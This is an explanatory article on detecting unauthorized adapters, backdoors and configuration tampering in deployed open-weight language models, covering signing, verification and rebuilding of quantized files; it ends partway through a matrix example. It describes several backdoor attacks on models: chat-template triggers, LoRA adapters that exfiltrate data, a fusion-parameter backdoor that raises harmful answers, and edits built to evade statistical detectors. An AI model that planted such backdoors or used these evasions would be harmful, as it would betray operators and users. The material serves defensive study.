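# Detecting unauthorized adapters and configuration tampering in deployed AI models by static analysis

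## What a deployed model consists of and what counts as tampering

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into short pieces called tokens, runs them through a series of calculations with billions of learned numbers called weights, and outputs one new token at a time. Many developers publish the weights of their models. Companies download these open-weight models, most often from the public repository Hugging Face, and run them on their own machines.

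A deployed model consists of the base model's weights, any adapters (small add-on weight files that adjust the base model), configuration files, a tokenizer, a chat template, a computational graph and the server program's settings. Anyone who can alter one of these parts can alter what the model does, often without touching the others. A defender therefore wants to know whether the parts still match what somebody approved, and whether any of them works against the operator or users. Comparison with a trusted record can settle whether the parts match, but inspection can only estimate whether a part is malicious.

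The running example is an invented firm whose office assistant answers questions from staff and drafts their e-mail. The assistant consists of an open-weight base model, the chat template that came with it, and one adapter that the IT department trained on the firm's own correspondence and then approved. The firm serves the assistant with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models.

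### The parts in the order a server loads them

Loading begins with the command that starts the server. According to vLLM's documentation page *Integration with Hugging Face*, the command's options select the model and the revision of its repository, and one option substitutes a different model's tokenizer. Two servers with identical files on disk can therefore behave differently if they were started with different options.

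The server then looks for `config.json`, a short text file with the model's type and dimensions. vLLM uses one field to choose a configuration class and another to choose the code that does the calculations. If neither vLLM nor Hugging Face's library recognises the model type, the library imports a code file from the model's repository, which it locates using a further field. Importing a code file executes it, so this step happens only when the operator has turned on `trust_remote_code`.

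In vLLM, the code that the server picks this way determines the computational graph, which is the list of operations and the connections between them. Some model formats, such as ONNX, store the graph in the model file itself, where an added operation can change the output without changing any weights. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes a tampered graph, built by the security company HiddenLayer, that rerouted the web addresses in a model's tool calls (its requests for another program to act).

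The next component is the tokenizer, a table that turns text into numbered tokens and turns the model's numbered output back into text. Divyanshu changed a single string in that table. The model still chose the same token numbers, but the table turned them into different text, including different commands in tool calls. The edit worked in all three common model formats that Divyanshu considered. In the office assistant, one such edit could send every link in a drafted e-mail through a stranger's server.

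The tokenizer's configuration usually also contains the chat template, a small program that runs on every request and combines the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies into the single text the model reads. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added fewer than ten lines to such templates, so that a hidden instruction entered the model's input whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. Factual accuracy on those messages fell from 90% to 15% on average, with no measured loss on other messages.

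The weights make up nearly all of the package by size. vLLM looks first for weights in the safetensors format, which cannot run code when loaded, and falls back on an older PyTorch format if it finds none. Changing very few weights can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights in Phi-2 (0.0002%), which made the model print a chosen marker word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked. Eight prompts are too few to show much about how the altered model would do on real work, but a casual user would probably have noticed nothing.

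Adapters are applied on top of the weights. The firm lists its approved adapter in the launch command, but a server can also load adapters in less visible ways. For instance, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, if the model folder contains a file named `adapter_config.json`, Hugging Face's library loads the base model named in that file and attaches the adapter.

According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, vLLM applies the `generation_config.json` from the model's repository unless the operator opts out. This text file sets defaults for sampling, the procedure that picks each next token from the likely candidates, so it can make answers more or less random.

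Publishers and operators often sign or hash the large weight files but leave templates, wrappers and configuration data easy to edit and weakly guarded, as *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) observes. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes if the contents change.) An assistant also depends on things outside the model stack, such as the documents it searches and the descriptions of its tools, and a matching hash for the weights doesn't show whether any of those have been altered.

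### What a LoRA adapter adds to the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular task, updates every weight and produces another full-size copy of the model. In *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the original weights and training only a small correction to them. Most adapters on public repositories use this method.

Take one weight matrix W of the base model, a table with d_out rows and d_in columns. Training produces two thin matrices for it: B, with d_out rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and d_in columns. The adapted model then calculates with

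W' = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank of the adapter and α a scaling constant that the trainer chooses. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the addition works entry by entry.

An adapter saves space by storing A and B instead of their product. Together they hold r(d_in + d_out) numbers. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 16 × 8192 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Suppose the office assistant's base model has seven billion weights in 32 layers, and the adapter modifies four matrices of this size in each layer. The whole adapter then holds 16.8 million numbers, as many as one of the 128 matrices it modifies. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 34 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the base model, so it is easy to share and easy to overlook.

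Checking only an adapter's weight file misses part of the formula, because the constant α is in the configuration file. Doubling α doubles the correction without changing A or B. Hugging Face's documentation describes a related setting that replaces α/r with α/√r, which makes the correction four times as strong at rank 16.

Because W' has the same shape as W, an engineer can also compute it once, save it in place of W and delete the adapter file. Hu and colleagues recommend this merging for speed, since the server no longer does an extra multiplication, and they note that subtracting BA restores W. After merging, a defender no longer has the adapter file, which is the most convenient thing to inspect. A defender with a trusted copy of W can still subtract it from W' and examine the difference, but one without that copy has only the merged weights to examine.

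An adapter file can contain complete replacements for some layers as well as thin matrices. Hugging Face's library includes these replacements when a trainer marks layers for full training, and the formula above does not apply to them.

Detectors of malicious adapters measure rank and singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each of which responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. Each of these pieces has a strength, called its singular value, and the rank of the matrix is the number of pieces whose strength is above zero. A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix typically has 4096 such pieces, whereas the product BA in a rank-16 adapter has at most sixteen. The strengths may be spread evenly or concentrated in a few pieces. If all sixteen are equal, the largest accounts for about 6% of their sum, but if one is ten and the other fifteen are one each, the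 largest accounts for 40%. The overall size of the correction, called its Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. These quantities take little computation. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, get the singular values of a rank-16 correction from a 16 by 16 matrix, which is far smaller than the correction itself.

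### Inspecting the files and running the model

Static analysis means inspecting files, settings and weights without running the model. For the office assistant, it would include hashing the files, reading the template line by line, checking the server's launch options and computing the adapter's singular values. Behavioural testing means running the assistant on a set of messages and judging its answers.

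The firm ultimately cares about how the model behaves, but testing its behaviour can't rule out a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger; otherwise the model acts normally. The defender does not know the trigger. It might be a phrase, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it might also involve a date, a language, a tool permission or several turns of conversation, which makes exhaustive testing impossible.

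A tester can guess the right kind of trigger and still fail to set off a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for a security filter, a model that labels incoming messages as attacks or as harmless. Twenty-five poisoned training examples taught an adapter to call any message harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. The filter still scored 95% on ordinary messages. References to other RFC documents also set off the backdoor, with an average success rate of 96%, but similarly built references to other bodies' standards had a success rate of only 17%. A tester who suspected that citations were the trigger and tried ISO numbers would usually have seen the filter work correctly.

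There are also too many adapters to test each one at length. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 10,000 on Hugging Face in January 2024, and by May 2026 Lelle wrote of hundreds of thousands on public repositories. Static analysis scales very well for some parts of the stack. Fogel and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer and template into one file, but those files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A determined team could read that many templates, but running 1.8 million models would be far harder.

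Running a suspect model is also risky. Its package may contain code that executes on loading, and a backdoored assistant with e-mail access can send e-mail during testing. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that a defender may have to screen many adapters before anyone has permission to run them.

The weakness of static analysis differs between parts of a deployed model. A person can read and understand a template or a configuration file, but not weights. Detectors that work from weights offer statistical evidence, though it is sometimes quite specific. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers a token of the trigger phrase without running the model. Lelle tested both a behavioural detector and a weight statistic, and found that the behavioural detector still worked on a larger base model, where the weight statistic largely failed. A defender who can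 run the model safely should use both static analysis and behavioural tests.

### Unauthorized changes and malicious ones

An unauthorized change is any difference from the approved stack. A malicious change makes the model act against its operator or users. A change is often both, but a defender who treats the two as the same will mistake harmless unauthorized changes for attacks and overlook malicious changes that somebody approved.

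An approved adapter can itself contain a backdoor. Red Hat, an enterprise software company, reproduced such a case in September 2026 with a fictional pharmaceutical laboratory. The 35-megabyte adapter made a useful assistant, but it also copied confidential research data to an outside address before answering. Of its 270 training examples, 130 were poisoned, and most of the rest taught it to behave well, including how to send legitimate e-mail. It leaked data on both prompts that contained confidential data and did nothing wrong on the two control prompts. With four prompts and a very small model, this is only a demonstration, and Red Hat sells products meant to address the problem. Still, if the laboratory had approved this adapter and recorded its hash, every later comparison would have shown no change. Tanveer notes that a checksum supplied with a malicious file "does not establish benign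 behavior". Digital signatures have the same limit, since they tie a file to its publisher but don't show what the file does.

An adapter can also be harmless but unapproved. Suppose an employee finds a translation adapter online and loads it into the office assistant. It translates well and does nothing else. Comparing the deployed model with the record correctly flags the adapter, because the firm doesn't know what it is running. A backdoor detector would also be correct to pass it, because it contains no backdoor.

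Suppose an engineer notices that the chat template puts a marker in the wrong place, which makes the assistant give poor answers, and corrects the file without a change request. The assistant is now better than the approved version, but the change is still unauthorized, and a hash comparison gives the same result as if an attacker had inserted a hidden instruction. Someone has to open the file and read the difference to tell the two apart. Verma and Zhang's *When Tokenizers Drift* makes a similar point about tokenizers, where a bug or an unchecked update can produce the same kind of change as deliberate manipulation.

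The firm's next step depends on the kind of change it has found. If the change was unauthorized, the firm should restore the approved copy and find out who made the change and why. If the approved copy is itself malicious, restoring it brings the problem back. A firm that never recorded what it approved is worse off than a firm in either situation, because it has nothing to compare the deployed model with.

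### Who is in a position to tamper

The original publisher, a redistributor or someone with access to the running server can tamper with a model. The tamperer's position determines which parts they can change and affects whether a comparison with the record will reveal the change.

The original publisher of a model or adapter controls the training data, the training procedure and the published files. In Lelle's account of this attacker, the publisher of an adapter cannot alter the base model, whose weights are public and have known hashes, and cannot access the servers of those who download the adapter. A dishonest publisher of the base model can alter everything in the package. In either case, the tampering happens before approval and the malicious version is the only one that has ever existed, so the files will always match the publisher's own record.

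Many people download models that a redistributor has converted. Large developers tend to release models at full precision, and volunteers convert them into smaller, quantized versions (with fewer bits per weight) that run on cheaper hardware. The redistributor cannot reach the training data or the user's server, but can edit the template, the tokenizer, the configuration and the weights before uploading the files. Fogel and colleagues assume an attacker who changes only the template, and note that users take a high download count as a sign of safety. Comparing the files with a record from the original publisher can expose a redistributor's tampering, but a record from the redistributor proves only that the files haven't changed since the redistributor sent them.

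An employee, an intruder or a compromised program on the same network may have access to the running server. The files on disk are the obvious target. NVIDIA's security team warns that write access to the tokenizer file, or to the folder where the server caches it, is enough to change how the model reads and writes text. Changes to the running process leave fewer traces than changes to files. If the operator has enabled the feature, vLLM accepts requests to load a new adapter while it runs, or to replace one under the same name. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* warns against using this in production outside an isolated and fully trusted environment. In development mode the server also accepts new weights, a feature that vLLM's *Online Serving* says can "alter model behavior".

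In Red Hat's demonstration, the team loaded the backdoored adapter into a running server, sent prompts and unloaded the adapter, after which the server again listed only the base model. The server wrote no files, so comparing the disk with the approved record would have revealed no discrepancy at any point.

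## Comparing a model package with a signed record of its files

A list of approved hashes is useful only if an attacker can't rewrite it. If the IT department kept the office assistant's hashes in the same folder as its files, an intruder could edit the chat template, hash it again and update the list, and every later comparison would pass. Signing the list prevents this. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the list, and changing one character of the list makes the check fail.

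*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) announced a common format for signing models in June 2025. The format is a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The tool most publishers use with it, `model-signing`, comes from Sigstore, an open-source project that also runs public services for signing software.

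### From a folder of files to a signed manifest

The tool first reads every file in the model's folder and computes its hash. A common choice is SHA-256, which produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-page configuration or 20 gigabytes of weights. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. An attacker who changes one weight therefore can't adjust the others to restore the original hash.

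The tool then writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash, so renaming a file or swapping the contents of two files also produces a mismatch.

One signature covers the whole manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that signing each file separately would let users mix signed files that don't belong together. Someone could combine the genuine weights of one release with the genuine tokenizer of another, and every signature would still be valid.

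The signature goes into a separate file, `model.sig` by default, so a publisher can sign an existing release without changing or repackaging the model's files. Inside `model.sig`, a statement holds the manifest, an envelope around the statement adds the signature, and an outer layer adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

A company can sign with its own key or with a certificate from its own certificate authority. By default, the tool uses Sigstore's "keyless" method, so the signer has no long-lived key to protect. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated build job presents its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate tied to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records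 the signing in an append-only public log. The signature file includes proof of the log entry, so verifiers can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

To verify a model, the user supplies the folder, the signature file and the identity that should have signed it. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool checks that the signature is valid, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed manifest. The second step is needed to catch tampering with the files, because the signature on the manifest stays valid if an attacker alters the weights and leaves the original `model.sig` beside them.

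### Missing, altered and extra files

Altering a file changes its hash and deleting a file removes its hash, so either change makes the new manifest differ from the signed one and verification fails. Red Hat demonstrated this for a missing file by signing Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model, and then deleting `config.json`. When the team verified the model again, the tool reported a signature mismatch.

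An extra file also makes verification fail by default, which is inconvenient for anyone who keeps notes, caches or their own adapters in the model folder. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that Sigstore's *Releases* describes as skipping files in the folder that are not in the manifest. With the option on, a successful check still confirms that every signed file is present and unchanged, but it no longer rules out other files in the folder.

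Verification that checks only the signed files can miss an unauthorized adapter. Suppose an intruder adds an `adapter_config.json` and an adapter to the office assistant's model folder. No signed file has changed, so verification passes, and Hugging Face's library attaches the adapter when it loads the model. Verification can also miss added weight files. If a publisher signed a package with weights in the older PyTorch format, vLLM could load an added safetensors file instead of the signed weights.

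Listing the exceptions by name is safer. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to skip two paths, both belonging to Git, the version-control program, but first to check that they haven't added, removed or modified anything else. If the firm needs its own adapter in the same folder, it can sign the whole folder again under its own identity.

The signer can create exceptions too. An example in Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation leaves `README.md` out of the manifest, which is harmless, but a signer could leave out the chat template in the same way. Since version 1.1.0, the signature file has listed the paths that the signer ignored, and the tool can skip them automatically during verification. Users then don't have to repeat the signer's options, but a user who sees "Verification succeeded" may not know which files the check skipped. The firm should read the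 list of ignored paths once, when it approves the package.

The verification program can also be wrong. Version 1.0.1 of `model-signing` fixed a bug in the command-line tool. After a failed verification, the tool had also printed that verification had passed, and it had exited with the code for success. A deployment script that relied on the exit code would have accepted any model. Repeating Red Hat's experiment on a copy of the model after installing or upgrading the tool is a quick way to confirm that the deployment script stops when verification fails.

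### What a valid signature proves

A successful verification proves that someone with control of a particular key or account signed a manifest, and that the files in the folder match it. The signer could still have been dishonest, or the files could be unsafe.

In April 2025, when Google and its partners released the first stable version of their model-signing tool, Google wrote that signing a model during training and verifying it before every use guarantees that users can trust it, assuming that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. That assumption does not rule out a dishonest publisher, or an honest one who trained on poisoned data. Red Hat's backdoored laboratory adapter could have been trained on a secure system and validly signed.

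A signature is also useful only if the verifier checks it against the right identity. An attacker can replace the weights, write a new manifest and sign it with their own account. Verification then fails against the real publisher's identity, but succeeds if the user copied the expected identity from the attacker's download page. The tool therefore has no default identity, and users need to get the right one from somewhere other than the package.

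An attacker who takes over the publisher's account is harder to stop, but the public log can help the company detect the misuse. Sigstore's announcement gives the example of a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name, which creates a log entry the company can see. Someone has to check the log, though, and in October 2025 Sigstore was still developing a program to monitor it automatically. A company that signs with an ordinary private key has no such log unless it builds one.

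A check on the signer's identity accepts anything that signer ever signed, as Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. Someone who controls the storage can substitute an older version with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher, and its signature will verify. Kliukovkin proposes that the check also require the expected model name and, where possible, the version.

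The firm can avoid this problem by recording the hash of the manifest it approved and accepting nothing else, which Kliukovkin calls digest pinning. This suits the office assistant because the firm already knows which files it wants, but somebody has to update the record for every approved change. Checking the signer's identity instead lets the firm accept a publisher's new releases without updating a record each time. The firm can also use both, checking the publisher's signature before it brings files in and the pinned hash before it runs them.

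*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), leaves the organisation that uses a model to decide which claims to accept and from which parties. The signature supplies a claim, for example that the model has a certain hash and that a certain party attests to it. CoSAI argues that leaving this decision to users makes it easier to respond to a compromise, since they can change their own policy without waiting for the publisher.

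### Signing only part of the package

A signed manifest can be valid without covering the whole model. Publishers often sign only the weights, and the signature then stays valid even if someone changes the chat template, tokenizer or configuration. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* found in August 2026 that altered wrapper code and metadata could change a model's answers when the signature left those files out, and concluded that signing must cover the whole bundle. The OpenSSF format allows this because one manifest can list weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, but the signer has to include them.

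For the office assistant, signing everything in the base model's folder would still not be enough, because the adapter may be stored elsewhere and the launch command isn't in either folder. The publisher's signature can't cover them, because the publisher has never seen them. The firm needs its own manifest, listing the base model, the adapter and a file containing the launch options, so that one signature covers the combination it approved. Separate signatures for the base model and the adapter would show that each is genuine, but not that anybody meant them to run together.

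### A worked case with six altered tensors

New model designs add parts that an old list of files to sign may omit. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model released in August 2026, about 51 billion of the 176 billion parameters (weights) form a memory table. The model looks up short sequences of tokens in the table and mixes the results into its calculations. A small set of other weights, which its designers call fusion parameters, controls the mixing.

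Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, who also built the chat-template backdoors, put a backdoor in this part of the model in *BADENGRAM* (2026). They changed only six tensors (named blocks of weights) among the fusion parameters, a total of 32.8 million numbers or 0.019% of the model, and left the rest, including the memory table, unchanged. In one test on harmful requests that the model should refuse, the altered version gave harmful answers to 47.8% of them with the trigger present and 0.9% without it. In a second test, with a separately trained version, the figures were 64.0% and 0.0%.

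A defender who hashed only the main body of the model, or the main body and the memory table, would have found no difference, so the team also wrote a verifier that checks the full set of files. The publisher signs a manifest that ties an approved version of the model to the hash of every weight file, including any memory files distributed separately. Before loading, the verifier checks the signature, hashes the files again, and rejects the model if a file is missing, altered or extra.

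Fogel and colleagues ran the check on the full 176-billion-parameter model. It accepted the clean version, rejected the backdoored one, and flagged exactly the six tensors that the attack had changed. They also compared the clean and altered files tensor by tensor and found no other differences, including in the metadata.

The test was expected to detect the change, so it is more useful as evidence that the procedure works on a model of this size and can locate the damage. A hash of a whole file shows only that something in the file has changed, and a weight file can contain hundreds of tensors. A verifier needs hashes of individual tensors to identify the six that changed. Version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's library hashes only whole files or pieces of files, so a defender using it would have learned which file had changed but would have needed a trusted copy to find out more.

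Fogel and colleagues list the cases that their verifier misses:

- The publisher signs a model that is already malicious.
- An attacker compromises the signing system or the build pipeline, and so obtains a valid signature for altered files.
- Someone changes the model at runtime, after the check.

The second case is close to the team's model of a real attack, in which an attacker rewrites the weight files and signs them again, working through a compromised model registry, a malicious mirror or a build system that republishes converted models. If the firm insists on the original publisher's signature, it will reject files that a mirror has signed again. It will also reject every honest conversion, because a quantized copy has different bytes and so matches none of the publisher's hashes.

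### Who signs, and who checks

Model signing has advanced further than signature checking. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and each signed model's page carries a badge. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, signed each model during upload, under the uploader's identity, and displayed the result to visitors. IBM signs Granite models but still labels the feature experimental.

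A badge shows that a signature exists, but not that the copy on the firm's server matches it, and checking that can take some work. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* covers NIM, the company's ready-made packages for running models. NIM automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but the user has to verify the signature separately by hand. The user finds out which version of the model the package uses, downloads that version and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's certificate and runs the verification command. This procedure checks the new download, so the result applies to the files the server loaded only if the two copies are the same.

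Kliukovkin's July 2026 study examined the same question in Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across many machines in groups called pods. KServe, an add-on for serving models, typically starts a small downloader in each new pod, which fetches the model from online storage or a site such as Hugging Face and passes it to the server. Kliukovkin found that publishers had begun to sign models, but that enforcement on this download path "remains manual". If someone has replaced the files in storage, the pod starts and serves the replacement.

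Kubernetes already has a place for such checks. Before it creates a pod, it passes the request through a stage called admission, where an operator's own software can reject or modify it. Many companies use this stage to refuse programs without a valid signature. Sigstore has extended it to models with an add-on that Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents as an early, alpha-stage version. The process works as follows:

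1. The operator writes a short configuration that gives the location of the model and its signature, and the identity that should have signed it.
2. The operator puts a particular label on any pod that uses the model.
3. When somebody asks Kubernetes to create a pod with that label, the add-on intercepts the request and inserts an extra program that has to finish before the server can start.
4. The extra program verifies the model. If verification succeeds, the server starts. If it fails, the program exits with an error and the pod doesn't start.

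The pod must have the label when Kubernetes creates it, and adding the label later has no effect until the pod is recreated. Unless the firm has another rule requiring the label, an intruder or a careless colleague can start the office assistant without the label and therefore without the check.

The add-on verifies files that are already on a storage volume attached to the pod. It doesn't control KServe's downloader, and software at the admission stage runs before the download, so it can't inspect the files. If the firm packages a model as a container image, the format Kubernetes uses for programs, the request can contain the image's hash, and an admission check can rely on Kubernetes to fetch exactly that image. With an ordinary download, the request contains only an address, and the files at that address can change. Kliukovkin concludes that the check has to run where the files arrive.

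Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed adding this check to the downloader. The downloader would compare the files with a pinned hash, a signature or both, and would refuse to start the server if they didn't match. It would also refuse if the signature file was missing or the verifier crashed, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The same attacker could then keep the assistant offline, which Kliukovkin accepts as the better outcome. A second mode would only warn and start the server anyway, which Kliukovkin says gives no protection. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal at the time of the study.

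The time hashing takes is a weaker objection than it may appear. Hashing requires reading every byte, and when Kliukovkin hashed a 140-gigabyte model after downloading it, the whole process took 53% longer, or about 20 extra minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. However, the test machine's disk was fairly slow, so the processor could easily keep up. With faster storage, hashing can become the bottleneck. Gan and Ghodsi found that a conventional processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion weights. Their system, Sentry, hashes on the graphics processors that run the model, up to 269 times faster than their conventional baseline.

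Sentry also shortens the time between checking the model and using it, because it hashes the weights as they arrive in GPU memory. The Kubernetes checks leave a longer gap. After they pass, the files sit on a volume that other programs in the pod may be able to change, and if the server alone crashes and restarts, it reads them again without a new check. Hardware attestation, in which the machine signs a statement of what it has loaded, can cover part of this gap.

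## Checking quantized and merged copies

A hash comparison works only if the file that runs is the file that somebody signed. Suppose the IT department wants to run the office assistant on ordinary desktop computers. The publisher's weights are 14 gigabytes, so the department downloads a 4-bit copy of about 4 gigabytes that a volunteer made in GGUF format. The publisher's signature covers the 14-gigabyte version, not the copy the firm will run.

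If the firm merges its approved adapter into the base weights, the resulting weights also match neither the publisher's hash nor the hash the firm recorded for the adapter.

The volunteer could sign the 4-bit copy, but the signature wouldn't show that the file came from the publisher's weights (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). Pinning the file's hash, as the launcher in *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) does, is useful once the firm has decided to trust the file. To decide that, the firm needs some way to connect the file to the signed weights.

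### Rebuilding the file from its source

Software developers have a method for this called reproducible builds, which lets anyone recompile a program's source code and check that the result matches the published program byte for byte. Liu and Tsai report that tests on one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, reproduce over 96% of its packages.

Rebuilding a quantized model means repeating the quantization, usually with llama.cpp, an open-source program that creates and runs GGUF files. Llama.cpp divides each weight matrix into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a small whole number called a code, so that the scale times the code is close to the original weight. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.33 gets the code 3, and the server later reads it as 0.3. In the common 4-bit types, llama.cpp searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. For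 this search, publishers often supply a calibration file that records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text.

Rebuilding a quantized copy requires the source weights, the recipe (the quantization type for each tensor), the calibration file, and the tokenizer and other metadata. It also requires the build environment, meaning the llama.cpp version, the compiler and its settings, and the processor type.

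Liu and Tsai checked whether publishers disclose enough for someone else to rebuild a quantized file bit for bit. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no GGUF weight file, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. They read the header of one file from each repository, a few megabytes of metadata at the start of the file. None of the 198 disclosed enough. For 148 of them, only the record of the environment and software version was missing. That figure is generous because it counts full-precision weights in the declared base model's repository, which are the wrong weights for a fine-tuned model. When Liu and Tsai required the repository itself to include a full-precision GGUF file, only 111 had retrievable sources.

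This information is missing partly because the specification in Debian's *gguf.md* has no standard fields for the compiler, the processor or the version of the program. It defines standard fields only for the version of the quantization format, the name of the person who did the quantizing and the name of the base model. It also lets people define their own fields, so a publisher could add the information today. Of the 198 repository descriptions, 19 named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the target processor or the relevant compiler setting.

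Missing records don't make rebuilding impossible, and Liu and Tsai tried it on four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Each has a 4-bit and an 8-bit file, eight files in all. Using only what the publisher's description specified, they reproduced one of the eight. Two further inputs closed most of the gap:

- **The full recipe.** The label on a 4-bit file, such as "Q4_K_M", doesn't fix the type of every tensor. This publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe does. The deployed file's header lists the types, so a verifier can copy them from there.
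- **A compiler setting.** A processor can calculate a × b + c in two steps and round after each, or in one fused step and round once. The results sometimes differ in the last digit. When two candidate scales are almost tied, that digit decides which one llama.cpp picks, and a different scale changes the stored weights.

With both inputs, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of the eight files exactly on an x86 processor (the type in most desktop computers and servers) and five on an arm64 processor. On arm64, two of the 8-bit files each failed because of one tensor. The two processor types store different codes for blocks that contain only zeros, so the bytes differed even though the numerical values were the same. One 4-bit file failed on both processors. It came from an older llama.cpp release that tailors its calculations to the exact processor it is compiled on. In the best attempt, 170 of its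 339 tensors matched.

Recalculating the calibration file isn't enough to reproduce a quantized copy exactly. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same sample text and the same release. None of its 186 entries matched the published version, though the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Quantizing with the recalculated file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to distribute the calibration file itself and include its hash in the signed record.

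Liu and Tsai recommend turning fused arithmetic off by default. In their test, this made two different processors produce identical files and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.06%, which was within the noise. A proposed change to llama.cpp would turn it off by default, but the developers had not merged it as of September 2026. Liu and Tsai also want the person who quantizes a model to sign a manifest of every input, so that independent parties can rebuild the file and publish whether it matched. All of this evidence concerns llama.cpp running on CPUs. Other quantization tools run on GPUs, where identical files may be harder to reproduce.

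An easier option for the office assistant is for the firm to download the signed full-precision weights, verify them, quantize them itself and record the hash of the result. The firm then has to trust its own copy of llama.cpp, but it no longer has to trust the volunteer.

### Why a close match isn't enough

If a rebuilt file differs slightly from the published one, a verifier might ask whether a change of compiler alone could explain the difference. Liu and Tsai measured such changes on a model with 1.5 billion weights, in units of the standard deviation of the weights in each tensor. Changing the compiler setting altered 0.22% of the 4-bit model's weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored code, as a tamperer would, moved a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as much. They therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard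 deviations.

When the two environments being compared were known, the count reliably detected random changes to as few as 0.02% of the weights in a tensor. However, some pairs of legitimate builds differed much more than others, with up to 0.19% of weights over the threshold. A verifier who doesn't know how the publisher built the file has to tolerate differences that large. With the alarm set to allow for them, the test caught every model in which at least 0.2% of the weights had been randomly altered. Below that level, about two million altered weights could pass as a legitimate difference between compilers.

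That leaves a lot of room for tampering. The backdoor that Tanveer planted in Phi-2 changed 0.0002% of the weights, a thousand times less than that. A second test, which measures the largest single change in the model, can catch a few big edits, but the margin was thin. Untampered files reached 2.36 standard deviations, and the smallest of the extreme edits reached 2.40.

Liu and Tsai then evaded their own tests. They edited one row of the table that the model uses to score candidate next tokens, keeping every edit under the 0.1 threshold. On two of three prompts, the model's top choice became the token they wanted. For example, it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of the statistics detected the edits, so Liu and Tsai rely on exact rebuilding, where changing one weight changes the hash. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a signed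 record that links a quantized file to its source and sets a maximum rounding error for each layer. The hashes in such a record are useful, but the error limit would not catch edits like Liu and Tsai's.

Rebuilding only a random sample of the file doesn't help much. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks, checking k random blocks has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−km/N) of finding an altered one. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If the attacker altered 100 of them, a 95% chance of finding one requires checking about 810,000 blocks. If the attacker altered only one, the same chance requires checking 95% of the blocks.

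An attacker can also build a model that misbehaves only after quantization, as Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) demonstrated for GGUF in *Mind the Gap*. A correct conversion of such a model passes every comparison with the original.

### Subtracting the base model from a merged copy

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) notes that subtracting the original weights from those of a model with a merged adapter gives exactly (α/r)BA. The difference therefore has rank at most r in each matrix the adapter changed and is zero in the others. Differences from ordinary fine-tuning have no such limit and usually have full rank.

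Here is a small case, with a 3 by 3 matrix and an adapter of rank 1:

```
   base W               suspect W'           W' − W
 0.5   0.2  −0.3      0.6   0.4  −0.4      0.1   0.2  −0.1
 0.1  −0.4   0.6      0.3   0.0   0.4      0.2   0.4  −0.2
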